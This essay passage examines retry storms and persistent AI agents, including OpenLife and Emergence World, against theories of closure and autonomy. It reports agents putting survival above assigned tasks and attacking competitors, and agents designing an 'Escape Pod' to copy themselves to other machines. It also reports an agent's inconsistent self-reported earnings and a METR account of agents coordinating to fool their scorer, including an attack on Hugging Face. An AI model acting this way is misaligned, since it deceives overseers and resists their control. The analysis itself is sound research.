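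All these studies describe agents in check loops, or in similar loops where the model's own output determines when the work is finished. The model's weights, the difficulty of the task and the harness explain the repetition, and none of the studies shows that a loop would continue once the conditions that started it were gone.

### How a short fault becomes a lasting failure

Retry storms happen between programs that depend on one another over a network. If a client, the program making a request, gets no answer within a set time, it usually treats the request as failed and sends it again. Retrying works well for a brief fault, unless the retries overload the service.

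*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named the general pattern "metastable failure". A temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback called the sustaining effect keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

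Suppose a service can handle 300 requests a second and receives 280. It answers them in order of arrival and can queue up to 600. A client that has waited one second times out and resends its request once. The service gets no signal that the client has timed out, so it still spends time on the abandoned request.

Now a fault stops the service for two seconds, and the queue fills with requests and retries. When the fault ends, the service is as fast as before, but each new request waits two seconds behind about 600 others, and its client gives up after one second. Every request therefore fails and comes back as a retry, so 560 requests arrive each second and the queue stays full. The service spends its time on requests whose clients have already given up.

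A retry storm, like a hurricane, needs a large enough disturbance to start it. A half-second stop would have done no harm, because about 140 requests would have been waiting at the end and the service could have answered all of them in time.

The load during a storm is D × (1 + r), where D is the number of new requests per second and r is the number of times each client retries. For the storm to end, this load must fall below the service's capacity. The table shows what happens in the example after the fault is gone.

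| Change | New requests a second | Retries a second | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 280 | 560 | Still failing |
| Turn some clients away | 200 | 200 | 400 | Still failing |
| Turn more clients away | 140 | 140 | 280 | Recovers |
| Stop retries | 280 | 0 | 280 | Recovers |

If clients retry each request once, new requests have to fall below 150 a second for the queue to shrink, about half of the 280 the service handled easily before the fault. If they retry three times, the limit is 75. At 140 new requests a second, the queue shrinks by 20 a second. After 15 seconds, fewer than 300 requests are waiting, so answers arrive in time and clients stop retrying. The rest of the queue clears in about two seconds, and the service can then handle 280 new requests a second again.

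Operators run services in this vulnerable condition because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90 per cent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

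### Outages that outlasted their causes

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, over the previous decade were metastable. Retries kept the failure going in more than half of the incidents. Engineers cut the load directly in over 55 per cent, and others restarted machines to empty the queues. Outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. These numbers don't show how common such failures are, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages. Many of the reports were also vague, so the researchers had to judge which incidents counted.

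AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a similar collapse. The trigger was a software fault that left DynamoDB, a database service, without a network address at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, relies on a manager program that holds a "lease" on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. The renewals needed DynamoDB, so the leases began to run out, and EC2 could not start new machines on servers without a lease.

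Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., and the manager began to renew the leases. It had so many to renew that each attempt timed out before it finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The manager could not make progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse." At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the manager's computers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease, about three hours after engineers fixed the original fault.

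AWS doesn't use the word "metastable", but the failure it describes fits the definition in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025): a self-sustaining congestive collapse. In the same outage, the program that sends network settings to new machines also had a large backlog and became slow, but AWS reports no cycle in which its delays created more work. It caught up after engineers reduced its load. A long queue alone is therefore not evidence of a retry storm.

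Language-model agents can also overload the companies that run their models. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of such failures, describes agents that retry at the same fixed interval during an outage and together prevent the provider from recovering. Its simulation sets 100 agents against a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. Serving one request from each agent would take nearly seven minutes, but agents that retry every second would send many more requests in that time. The simulation demonstrates the overload but does not show that it would continue after the outage. The proposed remedy is for each agent to wait longer after every failure, by a partly random amount, so that the agents don't all retry at once.

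The same retry rule can therefore produce a check loop or contribute to a storm. Retrying after an unusable reply costs money but does not make the next reply worse, whereas retrying when the provider is overloaded adds to the load that is making the calls fail.

Similar feedback can arise without any errors. Servers that run language models store partial results for each agent's earlier text to avoid reprocessing all of it at the next call. When memory is short, they may discard the results of agents that are waiting for a tool. When one of these agents makes its next call, the server has to redo the work, which lengthens the queue and can lead to more discarding. *Inside the Trap* (2026) cites several descriptions of this cycle, including a claim that a short overload can leave a server inefficient for a long time.

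### Comparing a retry storm with a flame

The retry storm in the worked example passes the test that distinguished a candle flame from a marble resting in a hollow. Two identical services may both receive 280 requests a second, yet one fails while the other works because only one had a fault an hour ago. If engineers block retries for half a minute, the failing service recovers with the same machines, software and new requests, because retries had been keeping its queue full. The storm can also end for lack of requests, for instance if demand drops below 150 a second overnight.

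A retry storm is a flame in the strict sense that it has a trigger, feeds itself and goes out when its supply fails. It still qualifies even though engineers wrote the retry rule, since people also make candles. The storm gets an extra request out of each existing client, much as a flame turns existing wax into fuel. This answers the stronger objection, that the storm brings in no new users.

By Montévil and Mossio's definition, the retries are inputs, not constraints, because the service uses up each one. The full queue is a better candidate for a constraint because it delays every request that enters it, while its length hardly changes as any one request passes through. It resembles the draught around a flame in this respect. Engineers set the service's speed, the one-second limit and the retry rule.

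A more detailed description might reveal a second constraint. Huang and colleagues found that the sustaining effect at Twitter was garbage collection, which clears memory that software no longer needs. In an overloaded server, a long queue could fill the memory, the extra clearing could slow the service, and the slower service could lengthen the queue. The queue and the crowded memory would then make different contributions and maintain each other, much as a hurricane's warm core and rotation seem to do.

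But the storm in the worked example needs only the queue, and removing the backlog would end both effects, so they look like consequences of one overload. Evidence against this would be an outage in which each effect was necessary and neither could be worked out from the other. The public reports that Huang and colleagues collected aren't detailed enough to establish that such an outage occurred.

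| Question | Check loop | Retry storm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Persists through its own effects? | No; the harness makes each attempt | Yes, while enough new requests arrive |
| 2. Which constraints does it make? | None, or the messages it adds to the context | The full queue |
| 3. Several that depend on one another? | No | Not in the worked example; unproven in real outages |
| 4. Changes its working under threat? | No evidence of it | No; it shrinks as the load falls |

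Many clients respond to failure by waiting longer between retries, or by pausing requests once too many have failed. This is a form of regulation, but it protects the service and helps to end the storm. Nothing in a retry storm detects that engineers are cutting the load or finds another way to keep the queue full.

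## Persistent agents that work to stay running

Engineers can give a persistent agent things a retry storm lacks, such as a reading of its balance, a record of what it has tried and tools that might earn money. In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues gave six agents all of these and watched to see whether they could keep themselves running.

### What carries over between sessions

The first agent, sami, started on 27 March 2026. It and a second agent, uro, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two others used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and one used Gemma, a smaller model that ran locally. The researchers gave them no tasks. Sami's original instruction was "Live freely", according to *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 2026), one of its blog posts, which the model itself generated.

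The researchers call each scheduled session a wake-up. In its first week, sami began each one with SOUL.md, which gave its name and start date, MEMORY.md, which recorded what it had done, and a log of the day so far. According to *I Woke Up 14 Times Today and Forgot Who I Was* (sami openlife, 2026), the log was already 400 lines long at eight in the morning on the fourth day.

Logs that grow at this rate soon exceed what a model can take in at once, so the researchers built a memory graph. Each node is a short statement about an event, a fact, a skill or the agent itself. Each link has a type, such as cause or motive, and a weight. The researchers use a language model to rate whether two statements are related in meaning and how strongly, whereas many memory systems strengthen a link whenever two items occur together. The graph can therefore connect a submission with its later rejection even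 if the two entries share no words. After ten weeks, the main part of sami's graph had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links.

Lookups follow the graph's links and need no model call. In a test with twelve questions, answering from the graph took 721 input tokens per question, compared with 20,226 for a method that showed the model an index of the whole memory. A model acting as judge rated the graph's answers slightly more relevant, but twelve questions are too few to show a real difference in quality. The reduction in tokens is much clearer, and it matters to an agent that pays for every call.

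Background processes turn these memories into instructions. One breaks recent activity into actions and outcomes, and a model writes an assessment of each. Another revises POLICY, a file about how to act, only when the same lesson recurs across several episodes. A third looks for patterns in the memory graph and proposes edits to SOUL and IDENTITY, the files that describe who the agent is. A separate "developer" process writes scripts for skills the agent lacks and asks a person for help with anything it can't build. Some changes to the code also went through a seventh agent, kei, which worked under human supervision.

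### Forty wake-ups

Early on, waking up used most of the first agent's daily budget, which shows how little control it had at the start. *$600 to Live* reports that over 40 wake-ups, five minutes apart, cost 85 cents of the daily dollar, or about two cents each. Each time, the model read the diary, found nothing to do, wrote a note about going back to sleep and stopped. At that price, waking every five minutes around the clock would cost about six dollars a day.

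A researcher ended the episode on the third morning by lengthening the interval to 24 hours. The agent had complained about the timer in its diary the night before, which may have prompted the change. Afterwards the agent took the name sami and rewrote SOUL as a greeting to the next session. Masumori and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a threat to an agent's persistence can reorganise how it describes itself. It is weak evidence of regulation, because taking a new name didn't save the agent any money. The researchers later let the agent change the interval, which gave it control over one of its costs.

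### Six hundred dollars

The fixed balance of 600 dollars ran out before any agent earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers paid a "basic income" of 15 dollars a day, so the experiment never showed what would happen if the money stopped.

The agent sami made its first sale on its 85th day, in mid-June. About a week earlier, it had compiled its essays into a short book and put it on a payment platform. A stranger bought the book for five dollars, enough to run the agent for eight hours at 15 dollars a day.

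*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out what an agent would have to earn to pay for itself:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period. The costs, in order, are model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and calls wasted on failures and retries. If sami spent its 600 dollars and then 15 dollars a day from 9 May, its costs by mid-June came to about 1,150 dollars, and the sale covered less than half of one per cent of them.

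The agent's own posts give different figures, which also conflict with one another. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, reports a budget of $30 a day and a $50 payment in the second week for building a bot. The $2,370 total is exactly 79 times 30, so it seems to have been calculated from the daily budget rather than taken from an account. *What $15 a Day Buys You*, also by samiopenlife, gives $870 after 58 days, which is 58 times 15. Both totals could be right only if the agent spent about $70 a day in the three weeks between them.

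The 50 dollars also conflict with the researchers' account, in which the book sale was the first income an agent earned outside any task they had assigned. The researchers may have assigned the bot job, but neither account includes such an assignment. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) advises researchers to check agents' self-reports against other records, because these reports can be deceptive or incomplete. Even by the agent's own figures, income covered only about 2 per cent of costs.

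Masumori and colleagues attribute the agents' difficulties to both the internet and the agents themselves. Websites require phone numbers and use puzzles to keep programs out, and sami's posts describe a ban from one publishing site, a suspension from another, and a marketplace that rejected every bid. The agents were also poor at directing themselves. The researchers found that a model that competently solves a problem it is given is markedly worse at working out which problems to solve to keep itself running.

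### What the researchers changed along the way

The most important confound is a change to the agents' instructions. OpenClaw's default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant with no goals of its own, told it not to pursue self-preservation, and encouraged it to stay silent unless someone addressed it. In late April the researchers removed all of this and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels in its transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other".

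Spontaneous activity rose steeply afterwards. The researchers counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so removing an instruction to stay silent would raise the count even if nothing else changed. They acknowledge that they can't separate emergent behavior from the effects of the new wording.

Besides creating accounts and repairing breakdowns, people added new processes and tools during the run, often because an agent had requested them in its output. The agents also knew about the project. The researchers kept its aims out of the prompts but did not hide them, and several agents discussed the research and suggested changes to it. An agent's message about survival may therefore repeat the project's own language.

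These confounds make it hard to say why the agents behaved as they did. They matter less for determining what the agents made, because the scripts, files and memory graph exist regardless of what prompted them.

### Which constraints the agents make

Files count as constraints on a session for the same reason a transcript counts as a constraint on a reply. The money is an input, like a cell's food, because calls use it up.

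| Constraint | What it shapes | Who makes or maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL and IDENTITY | How the agent describes itself in each session | The platform supplies a default and the agent rewrites it |
| POLICY | Which actions the agent favours | The agent's background processes |
| Memory graph | Which past events reach the model | The agent's background processes |
| Scripts for new skills | What the agent can do online | The developer process, with help from people |
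| Wake-up interval | When the next session starts | The researchers at first, later the agent |
| Trust records | Which messages the agent acts on | The agents |
| Model weights | Every output | AI companies |
| Harness and the code of the background processes | The order of calls and what goes into them | OpenClaw's developers and the researchers, with kei applying some changes |
| Servers | Whether anything runs | The researchers and hosting companies |
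| Accounts and platform rules | Where the agent can publish or sell | People and the platforms |

The agents began keeping trust records after one of them, liv, accepted an API key (a password for a software service) from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. They stored a trust level for each contact in memory, and later built a system in which established agents vouched for one another by signing records of each other's memory.

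Some evidence suggests that the self-made constraints affect what the agents do. Masumori and colleagues measured how easily they could tell the agents' self-directed texts apart. The separation rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. A fixed difference between the models cannot explain a rise, so the growing memories and files probably contributed, along with the changes to the prompts. The agents stayed almost indistinguishable in conversation with one another.

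### Do the self-made constraints need one another?

In a dependency graph of OpenLife, with an arrow from each constraint to whatever it helps to make or maintain, these are the main arrows, as far as the design shows them:

- From the memory graph to SOUL, IDENTITY and POLICY, because the processes that revise these files work from stored experience.
- From those files back to the memory graph, because they shape the sessions whose events the graph records.
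- From the weights, harness and servers to everything the agent makes, with no arrows back apart from small changes to the harness.

The first two arrows form a loop. The files and the graph serve different functions, whereas two wordings of the same sentence do not. They are also made separately and survive a pause, unlike the parts of a flame or a hurricane. The definition of closure, taken literally, therefore seems to fit them.

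The background processes and the memory graph fail the test that Mossio and Bich apply to the water cycle, because the sessions would continue without them. If the background processes stopped revising SOUL, its last version would stay on the disk and the timer would keep starting sessions. Without the memory graph, the sessions would have less information to use, but they would still start. Nothing would run without the weights or the servers. These conclusions come from the design, because the researchers ran no experiment that removed one part at a time.

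A defender of the loop could fairly answer that text needs upkeep even though it doesn't wear out. The log grows until the model can't read all of it, a script fails when a website changes, and a trusted contact may turn hostile. The memory processes prune and reweight the graph to keep it usable, much as a cell repairs its DNA. This upkeep makes the self-made constraints more than saved files. But an agent with a neglected memory would work badly, whereas a cell that stopped repairing itself would die.

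The answer also depends on what "sami" refers to. If it means the series of sessions, it needs money and servers to continue but could do without the files. If it means the particular character with its history, deleting the files would destroy it. *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* by samiopenlife (2026) takes the second view and quotes an earlier description of the handoff file as "a letter I wrote to a stranger". But the character needs no activity to stay in existence, since it could sit on a disk for a year without doing anything.

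Income could link what an agent makes to what keeps it running. If a script earned the money that paid for the sessions that maintained the script, the agent would have something like Kauffman's work-constraint cycle. The five-dollar sale is a very small example of this link. The agent would still depend on its host. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that shutting down the machine can disable even a self-funding agent, however much money it has. This dependence is only weak evidence against closure, though, because cells also depend on surroundings they did not make.

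### Degrees of autonomy

Masumori and colleagues consider an agent to have life-like autonomy if its own activity helps it continue to exist, and they treat this autonomy as a matter of degree. They call their memory and learning systems partial steps towards closure, but claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis". Their agents depend on budgets, platforms, people and other agents to persist, and the researchers see this dependence as part of how such an agent lives.

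This view shows progress that a yes-or-no test would miss. In March the agent did not control its own wake-ups. By June it could reset the timer, revise its own policy and sell a book. Its activity had begun to affect whether it kept running, though it was still not closed.

López-Díaz and Gershenson argue, as closure theorists, that autonomy begins only when a system's dependencies close on themselves. Until then, contributing more to its own upkeep doesn't make the system more autonomous. A laptop that dims its screen when the battery is low helps to keep itself running, but few people would call it slightly autonomous. Reviewers for an artificial-life conference made a related objection to a paper that sami submitted about itself. According to samiopenlife, in *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, they thought the claim to metabolic independence was incomplete because somebody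 else funded sami's budget.

The laptop is a problem for the graded view only if any contribution is enough. Masumori and colleagues could set a minimum, for example that the agent must find new ways to persist when the old ones fail. But they would then be relying on regulation, and the size of the agent's contribution would no longer be decisive. The closure theorist has the opposite problem, because the loop between the files and the graph meets the published definition as written. Excluding the loop takes a further requirement, missing from that definition, that the system must need it.

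Some writers use "closure" much more loosely. *Layered Mutability* (2026) uses "autopoietic closure" for cases where an agent's outputs become part of the data that reshapes its future substrate, as when a model trains on its own text. Maturana and Varela's definition, which *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) quotes in full, is stricter and requires a network that renews itself and marks itself off as a unit in space. A model that trained on its own output would change its weights but not produce the computers that run it, so it could meet the looser definition but not the older one.

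### What agents do when resources run short

OpenLife's agents changed their behaviour as their budgets fell. They moved from mass posting to pieces that only they could write, and from general platforms to better-suited ones. The researchers also report saving and waiting. They observed these changes in a system that people kept altering, and they had no comparison group on a secure budget. A proper test would give some agents a full balance and similar agents a shrinking one, then compare what they did before the money ran out.

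An agent reads its balance as a number separate from the money itself, just as a bacterium senses sugar separately from feeding on it. The agent can therefore act before it runs short, but a wrong number can mislead it. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five leading agents could estimate how much of a budget they had left as they worked. More capable agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between general ability and budget awareness. Training improved budget awareness, so the weakness may not last.

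Masumori and Ikegami found in an earlier simulation that agents short of resources could put their own survival before their assigned task and even attack competitors. The OpenLife researchers saw no harmful escalation or attempts to escape containment, but they do not treat this as a guarantee of safety, because people could halt any agent at any time.

In *Emergence World*, a larger experiment, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compared models under the same pressure by running five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Agents died if their energy ran out or if the others voted to remove them. The towns had the same rules, roles and starting resources, and differed only in their models.

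| Model running the agents | Alive after 15 days |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 |

The Grok population died out within four days. The GPT-5-mini town died out after seven because its agents neglected their own survival, as Angelo reported in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026). Each figure comes from one representative run, but Akkil and colleagues ran every set-up several times and saw broadly the same outcome. A model does not automatically act to replenish its energy in a world where energy runs out. Where agents did survive, much of the reason was the model's weights, which the agents had no part in making.

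### When groups lose members or support

A group might achieve a closure that its members lack if they could replace one another as a cell replaces its enzymes. In *Emergence World*, agents could create a new member by passing a proposal with 70 per cent of the vote, but none of the five populations gained one. In the mixed town, where most of the agents had died, a proposal for a newcomer called Lux passed and the town hall marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors had already written Lux a letter and a welcome protocol.

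OpenLife's agents designed an "Escape Pod" for a similar purpose. If an agent's host machine died and the other agents agreed that it was dead, an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere. The researchers describe the agents' shared systems as incomplete. Even with a working Escape Pod, the copied agent would still need somebody's server to run on.

Commercial projects have been less willing to keep running agents that don't earn enough to cover their costs. Product Hunt's *build or die* advertises a service that gives an agent a computer and a wallet and lets it run until the money is gone. Its maker claims that more than 20 agents have started and 13 have stopped running, including one that spent 11 dollars a day and lasted less than a week. Nobody has audited these figures, which come from an advertisement.

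Each agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, fetched a file of instructions from the platform's server every 30 minutes and carried it out as a checklist, according to *Form Without Function* (2026). After the platform redesigned the file around 1 March 2026, posts fell by 48 per cent. The comparison covers only four days after the change, and an earlier limit on comments had no visible effect, so the redesign may not explain the whole fall. Still, much of what looked like a self-sustaining society was agents following a file they had not written. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes the network as having largely wound down by 6 February, ten days after its launch, but the server was still issuing instructions in March, and sami's posts mention using the network months later.

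Another group, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026, organised itself much more closely. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the group was held together by a few coordinators that assigned work and by a common aim of fooling the scorer of its test. Many runs ended around 12 July for reasons METR does not know, including those of all the main coordinators of the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Work on the attack then fell sharply.
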